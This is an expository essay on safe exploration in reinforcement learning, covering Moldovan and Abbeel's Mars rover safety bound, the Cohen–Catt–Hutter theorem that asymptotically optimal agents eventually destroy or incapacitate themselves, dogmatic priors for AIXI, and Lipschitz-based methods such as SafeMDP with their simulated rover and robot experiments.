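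A rover that never left home would be perfectly safe, so the proof concerns whether one particular trip is safe. This is hard to tell because stones share switches. If every stone had its own switch, some setting would open them all, and the answer would always be yes.

### A bound the rover can compute

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the exact calculation by using a lower bound on the probability of getting home. They return to the averaged model but charge the agent for its uncertainty. For each state-action pair, they add the correction

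σ(*s*, *a*) = Σ E_β[ min(0, P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) − *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)) ],

where the sum runs over the next states *s*′, P is the true but unknown transition probability and *p* is its average under the belief. The correction is zero if the agent is sure of the probabilities and negative otherwise.

At the foot of the slope, let *q* be the probability that the ground is firm. The correction for each attempt is then −2*q*(1 − *q*). If *v* is the bound on the probability of getting home, and the rover keeps trying, then

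*v* = −2*q*(1 − *q*) + *q* + (1 − *q*)*v*,

which gives *v* = 2*q* − 1. If *q* is 0.8, the bound is 0.6, although the rover really gets home with probability 0.8. If *q* is 0.5, the bound is 0, the true probability is 0.5 and the uncorrected averaged model gives 1. The bound doubles the risk in each case. Moldovan and Abbeel also found in their terrain experiments that the correction was twice as large as it needed to be.

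The agent first finds the return policy with the best bound. Then, among the exploration policies that keep the bound at δ or above, it picks the one with the largest expected reward, including a bonus for visiting poorly known places. Standard software can solve both problems quickly. Because the agent relies on the bound, it rejects some trips that are in fact safe enough.

### Two experiments from 2012

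The first experiment uses a grid in which each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can always move down but can climb only one level at a time, and on entering a square it sees the heights of all surrounding squares. Under its belief, the five heights are equally likely and the squares are independent. The comparison agent has the same exploration bonus, adapted from R-MAX, but no safety constraint.

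In one of the maps, the safe agent avoids an irreversible move and uncovers the whole map, while the comparison agent gets stuck partway. In another, the safe agent at first rejects a move to the south-east because it has not found a way back. After observing more of the map from elsewhere, it determines that the move is safe. In a third, a move to the east is safe with probability 0.8, because one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the return. An agent with δ = 1 does not make this move, but one with δ at 0.6 or below does, because doubling the 0.2 risk gives 0.4.

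The second experiment simulates 15,000 steps on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 5,000 squares. An orbiting camera had measured the heights to within about a quarter of a metre. The rover starts with a blurred version of the resulting height map and improves it with its own sensors. Moldovan and Abbeel measure how much the rover learns by the fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain its map is.

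| Safety level δ | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned the least, less than half as much as the most cautious rover. Its exploration bonus had drawn it to unseen ground whether or not it could leave, and once trapped it had little left to observe. A rover that used the uncorrected averaged model did just as badly, even with δ set to 0.98.

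Among the constrained rovers, those that accepted more risk learned more. But the results cover one area and give a single figure for each setting, so we cannot tell from them how often a rover with δ = 0.70 would get stuck. No rover could explore at δ = 1, because the belief describes heights with a normal distribution, which always gives some probability to a slope too steep to climb.

### What the rover knows before it sets out

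The algorithm takes a belief about the terrain as input, and its safety guarantee depends on that belief. On Mars, the belief includes the orbital map and its error, the rover's climbing limits, the accuracy of its sensors, and the assumption that heights alone determine which moves succeed.

That last assumption lets the rover learn about moves it has never made. In both experiments, the rover learns nothing about the height of one square by measuring the next. But each height affects every move into or out of its square, up to sixteen moves, so the rover learns something about all of them from a single measurement. If the uncertainty about each move were independent, the rover could learn about a move only by making it, which was the problem at the junction. In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Moldovan and Abbeel describe correlated uncertainty as necessary for safe exploration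 for this reason.

The rover also needs a way to observe the ground before driving onto it. In the model, its height sensor has a typical error of about 2 cm at 20 metres and 10 cm at 100 metres, much smaller than the orbital map's. The agent on the grid revised its assessment of moving south-east, though the terrain was unchanged, because observations from squares it could safely leave had ruled out the possible terrains with no way back.

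Agents without such sensors have to get the information elsewhere. Shaik and Venkataraman trained a shield to estimate the chance of return, using labels from a simulator that can save a state, search for an escape and then restore the state. At the quarter setting, the shield cut the share of trapped runs from 63% to zero, but at three quarters it only cut the share from 89% to 88%. An ideal shield that used the simulator's results directly kept the share at zero at every setting. Real robots cannot save and restore their physical state, so they would need another source for this information.

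Later work on rovers has sometimes assumed even more. Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2023), in *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions*, compute return policies for a solar-powered rover that has to get back to sunlight before its battery runs out, even if random faults delay it. They assume that every square on the map is passable and that the average number of faults per kilometre is known, so the rover has nothing left to learn about its dynamics.

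### Does a Bayesian learner need an assumption?

A Bayesian could object that a belief is not a prior assumption, because the agent can give every terrain a nonzero probability and update those probabilities as it gathers evidence.

For the two environments at the junction, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B) × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

The data fit A and B equally well, so the last ratio is 1 and the agent keeps the odds the designer set until it goes through an exit.

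If its belief rules nothing out, an agent with δ = 1 can never make an untried move, for the reason given in the previous section. With δ = 0.98, it can make one if the terrains where it would be lost have a total probability of at most 2%. Those probabilities depend on the prior, so the agent still relies on the prior even though it has ruled nothing out.

The belief can also make the guarantee meaningless. Moldovan and Abbeel note that if the agent is certain that its environment is communicating, every policy is δ-safe for every δ. For a rover that is certain it can climb any slope, driving into a crater is therefore formally 100% safe, even if the rover cannot get back out.

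Enough data can correct a poor prior, but only under certain conditions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves upper limits on the probability of harm for a system that weighs many theories of the world. The limits require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. In the simplest case, where the observations are independent samples from one fixed source, the system's belief eventually settles on the true theory. This generally takes longer if the true theory's prior probability is lower. The proof for this case also requires all the theories to predict different data, but environments A and B predict the same data until the agent tries an exit. Even when the conditions hold, the limit on harm applies only after an unknown number of observations, and the rover may already be in a crater by then.

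### What the guarantee means if the belief is wrong

A δ-safe policy brings the rover home with probability at least δ on average over the terrains in its belief, but it may do much worse on the actual terrain. If the belief gives the actual terrain probability *w*, the risk of getting stuck there, multiplied by *w*, can be at most 1 − δ, so the risk is at most (1 − δ)/*w*. With δ at 0.98, this limits the risk to 4% if *w* is one half, but doesn't limit it at all if *w* is 2% or less. On Mars, where heights vary continuously, any exact terrain has probability zero, so the bound doesn't limit the risk on any particular one.

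The belief can simply be wrong about how common each height is. The probability of 0.8 for the move to the east assumes that all five heights are equally common. If the height that blocks the return actually occurs on half of all squares, the rover gets home with probability 0.5, but it still calculates a probability of at least 0.6.

More data would correct that error, provided the rover's belief allows the frequencies to differ, because the rover can count the heights it sees. But more data cannot correct an error about something the belief leaves out. Only heights matter in the Mars model, so a level patch of soft sand that traps the wheels has probability zero. Even with perfectly accurate height measurements, the rover would find the patch flat and conclude that it was safe to cross.

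## An agent required to do well eventually in every environment

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover stays out of a crater unless it is likely enough to get back, so it may never reach the best spot if that lies at the bottom of one. A designer might therefore require an agent to eventually act as well as possible in every environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent that meets this requirement will destroy itself with probability 1 if the environment is not too generous and the agent keeps having ways to do so.

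### Optimal in the end

The theorem covers far more environments than MDPs, and the agent is never reset in any of them. An environment here is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, which may depend on the entire history. The only restriction is that a computer program could calculate these probabilities to any desired accuracy. One such environment gives a reward of 1 when the agent correctly labels the current step number "prime" or "composite", and 0 otherwise. Others follow one set of rules for a million steps and then switch to another.

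Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the average of

(1 − γ)(*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …),

where *r*₀ is the next reward, *r*₁ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The factor 1 − γ keeps values on the same scale as rewards, so a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined two versions of eventual optimality in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Let V_best(*t*) be the highest value any policy could achieve from the agent's situation at step *t*, and V_agent(*t*) the value of the agent's own policy from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap V_best(*t*) − V_agent(*t*) tends to 0 with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over all steps so far tends to 0.

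A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them shrinks to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes an example with two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0. An agent that pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps. It meets the weak standard in this environment but not the strong one, because the gap is at least 1 − γ at every mistake.

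Both standards are lenient in the way Plaut and colleagues described, because V_best starts from wherever the agent is now. An agent already in Hell therefore has a gap of zero and counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this in 2011, and *AIXIjs* (2017) recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" for this reason.

A stricter standard is to keep regret low, where regret is the gap between the agent's total reward and what the best policy would have earned from the first step. The Heaven or Hell problem already shows that no agent can meet this standard in every environment. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider their result more substantial, since it shows that even the more lenient standard of eventually doing well in every environment dooms the agent.

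### Agents that meet the standard

If no agent could be asymptotically optimal, the theorem would apply to nothing. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable way of discounting, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) meet this standard with a randomised agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from exploring.

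Randomness helps because an agent can let its chance of exploring shrink to zero without ever stopping. If it explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, it explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps, but infinitely often if it runs forever.

At least two other agents meet the weak standard. One uses Thompson sampling: it repeatedly draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. The other, BayesExp, explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough. All three agents are mathematical idealisations because they consider every computable environment, which no real computer can do.

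### Why the agent has to try everything

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to test such a possibility, even if it thought success unlikely.

Suppose an agent keeps returning to the edge of a cliff. A net below catches it 99% of the time and puts it back at the top, and otherwise the fall is fatal. The "Try Everything" lemma implies that if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent returns to the edge infinitely often, it also steps off infinitely often, with probability 1. The proof is by contradiction:

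1. Suppose the agent steps off exactly *n* times and then never again, although it keeps coming back to the edge.
2. Construct a second environment, H, that matches the true one until the agent steps off for the (*n* + 1)th time. From that moment on, H pays the maximum reward of 1 forever. A program for H needs only the program for the true environment and a counter, so H is computable. The agent must therefore be eventually optimal in H too.
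3. The agent never steps off for the (*n* + 1)th time, so it never sees a difference between H and the true environment, and it behaves the same way in both.
4. In H, V_best is 1 whenever the agent is back at the edge, because one more step would bring it the maximum reward forever.
5. The agent's own rewards in H are the same as in the true environment. If their value stays below 1 by some fixed amount, so does V_agent.
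6. The gap in H is therefore larger than that amount infinitely often. It does not tend to zero, so the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

Stopping after exactly *n* tries therefore has probability zero for every *n*, and summing over *n* shows that stopping after any finite number of tries also has probability zero. If the policy is random, step 5 also needs the fact that, in the runs where the agent never steps off again, its chance of ever doing so tends to zero, so its value in H approaches its value in the true environment.

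The full lemma covers any recurring situation that a program can recognise, and any computable policy the agent could follow from there for a fixed number of steps. The proof extends the result one step at a time. Suppose the agent makes the first two moves of a three-move manoeuvre infinitely often but completes it only *n* times. Then it is infinitely often one move away from completing it again. In an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after the next completion, V_best is 1 at each of those moments, and the same contradiction follows.

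The agent must still meet this requirement however much evidence it gathers. After a thousand falls into the net, it can rule out the environments in which one of those falls leads to permanent maximum reward, but the environment in which the next fall does so is still consistent with its observations.

Step 5 relies on Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven assumption, which is that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. An agent that already received the maximum reward forever would have nothing to gain from H, so it could stop exploring and still be optimal. The assumption allows an agent to receive a reward of 1 infinitely often. For example, if γ is 0.9, an agent that repeatedly receives 1 on nine steps and 0 on the tenth never has a value above about 0.94.

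Designers could break the assumption by giving the agent the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues reply that this would basically amount to freezing its policy. They add that all existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even where the assumption fails.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

According to the theorem, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if and only if some recognisable situation recurs infinitely often and following some computable policy from there for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε.

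By the lemma, if the event stays accessible, the agent infinitely often follows the policy that can cause it. Each separate attempt fails with probability at most 1 − ε, so the probability that *N* attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)*ᴺ*, which tends to zero as *N* grows. At the cliff, where ε is 1%, the agent has less than a 5% chance of surviving 300 falls and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

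If the event is the agent's own destruction, either the agent is destroyed or it ends up unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. An agent at the bottom of a walled pit can no longer reach the edge of the cliff, so it is incapacitated at least with respect to falling off.

The proof works for any event, so it does not depend on what counts as destruction. Destruction could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect its observations or rewards. The theorem also applies to good events. For example, an agent that keeps having a one-in-a-million chance of composing a great symphony will eventually compose one, unless it loses that chance first.

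The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it requires the recurring situation to take up a positive share of the agent's time in the long run. If the agent reached the cliff edge only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it could always decline to step off and still be weakly optimal.

### What changes at the junction

In the two-environment argument, an agent that could wait at the junction could stay safe forever. Requiring eventual optimality rules this out. Suppose waiting pays 0.5 per step, the safe exit leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other exit leads to 0 forever. An agent that always waits falls 0.5 short of the optimum at every step in both environments, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An agent that leaves by the wrong exit is asymptotically optimal, because nothing it could do afterwards would earn more.

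Cohen and colleagues' theorem also has a stronger conclusion. At the junction, an agent that had to move faced a risk of at least 50% in one of the two environments, but it might have been in the other. The theorem applies to the environment the agent is actually in, and the probability is 1.

An agent that is 99.99% sure a fall would bring it nothing good must still try falling, because it has to be eventually optimal in the unlikely environments as well as the likely ones. It could avoid the fall only if a prior assumption entirely excluded the environments where falling is beneficial.

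### A Bayesian agent that stops testing

An agent that maximises its average reward under a prior can decide that an unlikely environment is not worth the risk. The best-known example is AIXI, the idealised agent in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, whose prior gives some probability to every computable environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI achieves the highest expected reward under its prior, but not the highest reward in every environment.

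Cohen and colleagues illustrate how such an agent can stop exploring with a much smaller prior. There are two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The test action gives 0 at first, but from some unknown step *i* onwards it may give 1. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to the environment in which the test action never gives a reward, and 1/(2(*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)) to the one in which it gives 1 from step *i*. This probability is 1/4 for step 0 and 1/12 for step 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

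An agent that never tests has a value of 0.5. If it tests once, at step 0, it has a 1/4 chance of finding that the test pays, and then it can collect 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and returns to the safe action, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The value of this plan is

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

so an early test is worthwhile.

Now suppose the agent tests at step 100 and receives 0. This excludes every environment in which the test pays from step 100 or earlier, and the probability that it never pays rises to 102/103. Another test is worth at most

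102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455,

even if the test paid off immediately in all the remaining environments. That is less than 0.5, so the agent takes the safe action. The safe action pays the same in every environment and teaches the agent nothing, so its beliefs stay as they are and it never tests again. The same calculation rules out further tests after a failure at any step from 9 onwards.

If the test pays from step 200, the agent earns 0.5 forever instead of 1, so it is not asymptotically optimal. But under its prior, this environment had a probability of only about 1 in 81,000, and if further tests had been dangerous, stopping could have saved it. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, given what their theorem implies for agents that don't.

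### Stopping in the wrong place

A Bayesian agent that stops exploring is not necessarily safe, because its prior determines where it stops. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

For any computable policy, such as always turning left, a prior can assign very high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. While the agent turns left, it sees no evidence against this environment. If it assigns the environment 99% probability, any other move has an expected value of at most 0.01, so the agent keeps turning left as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

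This prior still gives every computable environment a probability above zero, so an agent can rule none of them out and still never explore. The policy it keeps following may be timid or reckless. A footnote in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes the same point about AIXI, which may avoid traps or end up in them depending on its prior.

Wei Dai, commenting on Cohen's forum post about the theorem, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, asked why we shouldn't require Bayesian optimality instead of asymptotic optimality. Cohen replied that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, so we can infer little about how much an agent will explore from knowing that it is Bayes-optimal. He agreed that a Bayesian agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no reason to expect it to get the balance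 right. Any safety guarantee for a Bayesian agent has to come from its prior, as it did for the Mars rover.

Adding exploration fixes the failure to learn but brings back the danger. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that components such as Thompson sampling can alleviate AIXI's failure to become optimal. But the theorem applies to any agent with enough added exploration to be asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter had already observed that BayesExp must take exploratory actions even when it predicts that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

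### How much the theorem proves

The theorem gives no time scale, so an agent can be certain to die eventually and still face a risk that no designer needs to worry about. Suppose an agent's chance of trying something dangerous at step *t* is 1/*t*, and each attempt is fatal with probability 1%. Over an unlimited run it dies with probability 1, but its chance of having died reaches one half only after nearly 10³⁰ steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take more than a thousand times the age of the universe.

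The danger can also be urgent. Cohen and colleagues ran approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gives a reward of −30 forever. These agents explored until they fell into the traps. How quickly they failed depended on how common the traps were, which the theorem does not address.

The formal definition of "incapacitated" is broader than the word suggests. An agent that puts up a fence it can never remove counts as incapacitated because it has made the fall inaccessible, even though it has lost little else. The definition also requires the same minimum probability ε every time. So if the agent keeps improving its net, making each fall half as likely to kill it as the one before, its destruction counts as inaccessible although it never becomes impossible.

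Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, but they argue that a person or an autopilot would lose a huge amount of capacity by losing every means of self-destruction. This is plausible if destruction includes every kind of disaster, since preventing one kind leaves all the others possible. The argument doesn't cover an agent whose protection keeps improving, and for such an agent the theorem is less bleak than its name suggests.

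The most important objection, raised by a commenter on Cohen's post, is that the class of environments includes universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. Someone who knows that the laws won't change can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen answered that we are only "pretty sure" they won't change, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty we must still choose between forgoing knowledge and destroying ourselves.

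The commenter is right that the proof depends on strange environments that an engineer would not normally plan for, such as a cliff that turns into heaven on the 1,001st fall. But the class can be much smaller than the set of all computable environments. For a single action, the proof uses only the true environment and one version of H for each possible number of tries. If the class contained only the versions in which the reward arrives within ten tries, the agent could stop after ten.

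The paper defends its large class of environments on the grounds that the real world is not a small MDP with fully visible states. If the problem arose only in such MDPs, one could hope that it would disappear as AI advanced. The result applies to any agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Read this way, it supports the commenter's point, because knowledge that rules out the strange environments is a prior assumption.

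Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for a newsletter, accepted the result but thought that some exploration can still be safe. Once an agent has a good model, it can explore where it is unsure of the reward but confident that exploring will do no permanent harm. His example was trying a new food, when he might dislike it but is quite confident it won't kill him. Such an agent gives up asymptotic optimality because it never tests what it believes is deadly, and its safety depends on the model being right about what is deadly.

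When asked what weaker guarantee might still be useful, Cohen said there was no really good answer and suggested only that an agent could aim to do as well as a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen took the same approach in 2026. They state that an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments, and they require their agent to match the best of a set of trusted mentors instead of the best possible policy.

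## Exploring outwards from known safe states with a Lipschitz bound

The impossibility proofs so far have relied on environments that change without warning at the first untried action. A Lipschitz bound, which is a known limit on how fast a function can change with distance, rules out many of them. A function *f* satisfies the bound with constant L if

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ L × d(*x*, *y*)

for every two points *x* and *y*, where d is the distance between them. If the ground never rises or falls by more than half a metre per metre, for example, a surveyor who measures the height of one spot also learns something about every spot around it. An agent can use this to extend its safe seed outwards, a little at a time. How it does so depends on whether it is unsure which states are safe or where its moves lead.

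### Known moves and unknown safety

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* presents SafeMDP, an algorithm for an agent that knows exactly where each move leads. The agent doesn't know the safety function *r*(*s*), which assigns each state a number that must never fall below a threshold *h*, and can measure *r*, with noise, only in the states it visits. To rule out sudden jumps from one state to the next, the paper assumes that *r* has a Lipschitz constant L and that the agent knows it.

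Suppose the measurements show that *r* is at least *l*(*s*′) at a certified state *s*′. At a distance d(*s*, *s*′), the value can have dropped by at most L × d(*s*, *s*′), so the agent counts *s* as safe if

*l*(*s*′) − L × d(*s*, *s*′) ≥ *h*.

With a lower bound of 2, a threshold of 1 and L = 0.5, this covers every state within a distance of 2.

If the true constant is 1, the value can fall twice as fast as assumed. At a distance of 1.5 it may be only 0.5, below the threshold, yet the agent counts that state as safe. The correct radius is 1, so on a two-dimensional map only a quarter of the area the agent counts as safe is proven safe. A constant that is too large causes no danger but can stop exploration. With L = 2 the radius shrinks to 0.5, and on a grid whose squares are 1 apart the agent can't certify any new squares.

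A state with a good safety value can still be a trap, like the floor of the crater. SafeMDP therefore also requires that the agent can reach the new state in one step from a state it has already certified, and can return using only states that pass the Lipschitz test. These conditions make the move a certified action, because the same retreat is safe for every function *r* that fits the measurements and the bound. The agent then moves to the most uncertain certified state where a favourable measurement could enlarge the safe region, measures there and repeats the test.

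The lower bound *l* comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of *r* at each state together with a standard deviation σ, which is small near past measurements. The agent uses the interval

prediction ± √β × σ,

where a larger β gives more caution. It also keeps the tightest limits found so far, so later measurements never remove a state from the safe region.

The paper proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits a state below the threshold and, after finitely many measurements, has found the whole region it could reach safely, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof needs a safe seed whose states are connected to each other, bounded noise, the constant L and one further number, a bound B on what mathematicians call the norm of *r*. This norm measures how large and how wiggly *r* is, judged by the statistical model's own standard of smoothness.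 B matters because it enters the formula for β:

β = 2B + 300 γ log³(*t*/δ),

where *t* counts measurements and γ is the most that *t* measurements could reveal about *r*.

### A second test on Mars

In the SafeMDP experiment, a simulated Mars rover that could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees explored an area of 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The model assumes that every move succeeds, as it would on flat ground, so only the safety function accounts for steep slopes. The safety value of a move is the height of the current square minus the height of the next. With a cautious limit of 25 degrees, the rover may climb at most 47 cm in one move. Downhill moves always pass this test, so only the requirement that the rover be able to return keeps it out of a crater it couldn't climb out of.

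SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds of measurement without attempting an unsafe move. It needed both the return condition and the safety threshold to do this. A version without the return condition soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target, and one without the safety threshold crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted a slope that was too steep.

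This rover, unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's, could learn about the height of one square by measuring its neighbours, because its Gaussian process assumed that nearby heights are similar. The experiment did not test the Lipschitz rule itself, because the rover judged safety from the Gaussian process alone and used L only to decide where to measure. It also used β = 2, whereas the theorem's formula, with δ at 1%, would have started at about 29,000 times γ. The smaller value was meant to show that less cautious settings can be safe in practice, and the model's other settings had to be tuned so that the rover stayed safe but still explored.

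### Unknown moves

Bıyık and colleagues apply Lipschitz bounds to the dynamics, so their agent needs neither a safety function nor a model of where its moves lead. They make three assumptions:

- The environment is deterministic, and the agent sees exactly where each move takes it.
- The agent starts in a safe seed and already knows a sequence of moves between any two states in it.
- The agent knows two Lipschitz constants. If it takes the same action from two states, the results are at most L*ₛ* times as far apart as the states were. If it takes two different actions from one state, the results are at most L*ₐ* times as far apart as the actions.

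Here, a state counts as safe if the agent can return from it to the seed. This definition excludes every trap, but it would accept a state that damages a robot without preventing its return.

Suppose the agent has tried action *a*′ in state *s*′ and arrived in *s*″. It is now considering an untried action *a* in state *s*. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the unknown next state. Going from the tried pair to the untried one in two stages, changing first the action and then the state, gives

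d(*f*(*s*, *a*), *s*″) ≤ d(*f*(*s*, *a*), *f*(*s*′, *a*)) + d(*f*(*s*′, *a*), *f*(*s*′, *a*′))

≤ L*ₛ* d(*s*, *s*′) + L*ₐ* d(*a*, *a*′).

The next state must therefore lie in a ball of this radius around *s*″. The action is safe if the whole ball lies inside the region the agent has already certified.

If the action is the same and only the state differs, the second term is zero. With L*ₛ* = 1.5 and states 0.4 apart, the radius is 0.6. If the nearest danger is 0.7 from *s*″, the agent can take the action. If the states are 0.5 apart, the radius is 0.75 and the agent can't take it. "Danger" has to include every state the agent has not yet certified, because the agent has no proof that it could get back from there.

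A second observation can show that the rejected action is safe, because the next state must lie in both balls. Suppose the states lie on a line, with *s*″ at 0, the danger at 0.7, and the states to the left of the danger certified safe. The first ball runs from −0.75 to 0.75. If another tried pair gives a ball from −0.9 to 0.3, the next state must be between −0.75 and 0.3, so the action is safe.

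The guarantee is deterministic, but it fails if the constants are too small. If the true L*ₛ* is 2, the action that the agent accepted at a distance of 0.4 could end 0.8 from *s*″, beyond the danger at 0.7. Bıyık and colleagues assume that estimates of both constants are available beforehand, and they note that overestimating them preserves the guarantee and only slows the agent down.

### Robots on mud and hills

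Bıyık and colleagues' first simulation shows how the safe region grows. A robot jumps along a line that is dry between −3 and 3. Beyond that, the mud gets deeper and shortens its jumps, until the robot can't move at all at −9 or 9. The dry stretch is the seed, the largest possible jump is 12, and Lₛ is 3.

Suppose the robot has jumped 3 to the left from 3 and landed at 0. With a Lipschitz constant of 3, the same jump from 3.2 must land within 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of 0, which is on dry ground. The robot can safely go to 3.2 because it knows how to get back before going there. The same observation certifies every state up to 4, where the possible landing points run from −3 to 3 and just fit inside the seed. A jump from 4 would actually land at 1.5, because the mud would shorten it to 2.5.

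A robot that explored at random learned quickly because it took long jumps, but it got stuck after only a few. The safe robots did not get stuck, and the most efficient of them chose the action it expected to reduce its uncertainty most per step, including the steps needed to get into position.

In the second simulation, a robot with short jumps explores a dip between hills that become too steep to climb back over. The slope keeps getting steeper, so no single Lipschitz constant holds everywhere. Bıyık and colleagues used L*ₛ* = 1.4 and limited the sampled states to those between −6.9 and 6.9. Their formula for the hills implies that 1.4 is large enough in that range but too small beyond about 7.5 in either direction. The constant was valid only because they knew the shape of the hills and chose the range to fit.

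Safe exploration was also slow in this environment. Exploring at random did not strand the robot, because its jumps were short and the inner slopes pushed it back towards the middle. Random exploration also enlarged the known safe region faster than choosing randomly among safe actions. Another safe robot, which always sought the largest immediate expansion, reached −6.2 on one side but only 1.7 on the other, because it kept returning to the edge it already knew. None of the methods found the whole safe region within 600 actions.

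Both simulations are one-dimensional. Bıyık and colleagues point out that the number of states on the boundary of the safe region grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and their agent has to explore that boundary piece by piece.

### Why the seed is indispensable

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast safety values change but not how low they are. Subtracting 10 from the safety value of every state leaves L unchanged but may make every state unsafe. Without a known safe state to start from, the agent can't tell these two environments apart, however small L is. For the same reason, a Lipschitz bound on rewards still permits a catastrophe, which matters for the agents with mentors discussed later.

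SafeMDP can start from a single safe state with an action that leads back to it. At first the agent knows only that the safety value there is at least *h*, so the Lipschitz bound gives a safe radius of zero around that state. The agent has to measure the value and find that it is above *h* before it can certify any other state.

When the dynamics are unknown, a seed of one state is usually too small for exploration. Suppose the seed contains only *s*₀, with one action known to lead back to it. To certify a different state *s*, the agent must already have certified every state in a ball around *s*₀ whose radius is at least L*ₛ* times the distance between *s* and *s*₀. If L*ₛ* is 1 or more, that ball contains *s*, which the agent has not yet certified. The test therefore fails for every *s*, and the region never grows. The agent needs a seed large enough that an imprecise return still ends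 in a safe state.

Even a large seed doesn't help the agent cross a gap, such as an unsafe trench between two safe plateaus on a line. In SafeMDP, a measurement on the near plateau certifies every state within some radius. If that radius reached the far plateau, it would also cover the trench and the agent would certify unsafe states, which can't happen with a correct L. The same holds for Bıyık and colleagues' agent. All its experience comes from the near side, so any state in the trench is closer to that experience than the far plateau is, and has smaller balls for the same action. If the agent could prove a return from the far plateau, it could also prove one from the trench.

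A robot that could easily jump the trench therefore never reaches the other side unless there is a safe way round. The two algorithms already use all the information that a Lipschitz bound provides here. To cross, the agent needs a different kind of assumption, such as a known similarity between distant states, which the next section covers.

### Cheaper computation and uncertain motion

Two algorithms from 2026 extend SafeMDP, and both keep its assumption that the agent knows the transitions. The first addresses SafeMDP's running time. The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long.

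*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. A new measurement changes the averages only within a fixed distance λ, so the computation per update doesn't grow over time. The true value changes by at most Lλ over that distance, where L is the Lipschitz constant, so the agent bounds the error of each average by Lλ plus an allowance for noise. More data shrink the allowance but not Lλ. The advantage is that the safety proof needs L but no norm bound.

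They tested the method on real Martian terrain, with a slope limit of 29 degrees. It certified nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, and explored in 0.79 seconds instead of 10.73. It entered no unsafe states, while the earlier method entered one.

Murali and colleagues set L to 0.08 for both the randomly generated maps and Mars, without deriving the value from either. The Mars test measures safety as the negative of the slope's tangent, so a 29-degree slope gives the threshold of −0.554. If the average slope around a spot is zero and the noise allowance has shrunk to zero, the agent certifies everything within about 6λ of the spot as safe, since (0.554 − 0.08)/0.08 ≈ 6. If a crater's edge steepens from level to 29 degrees over a shorter distance, the Lipschitz assumption is false there and the agent could drive onto the edge.

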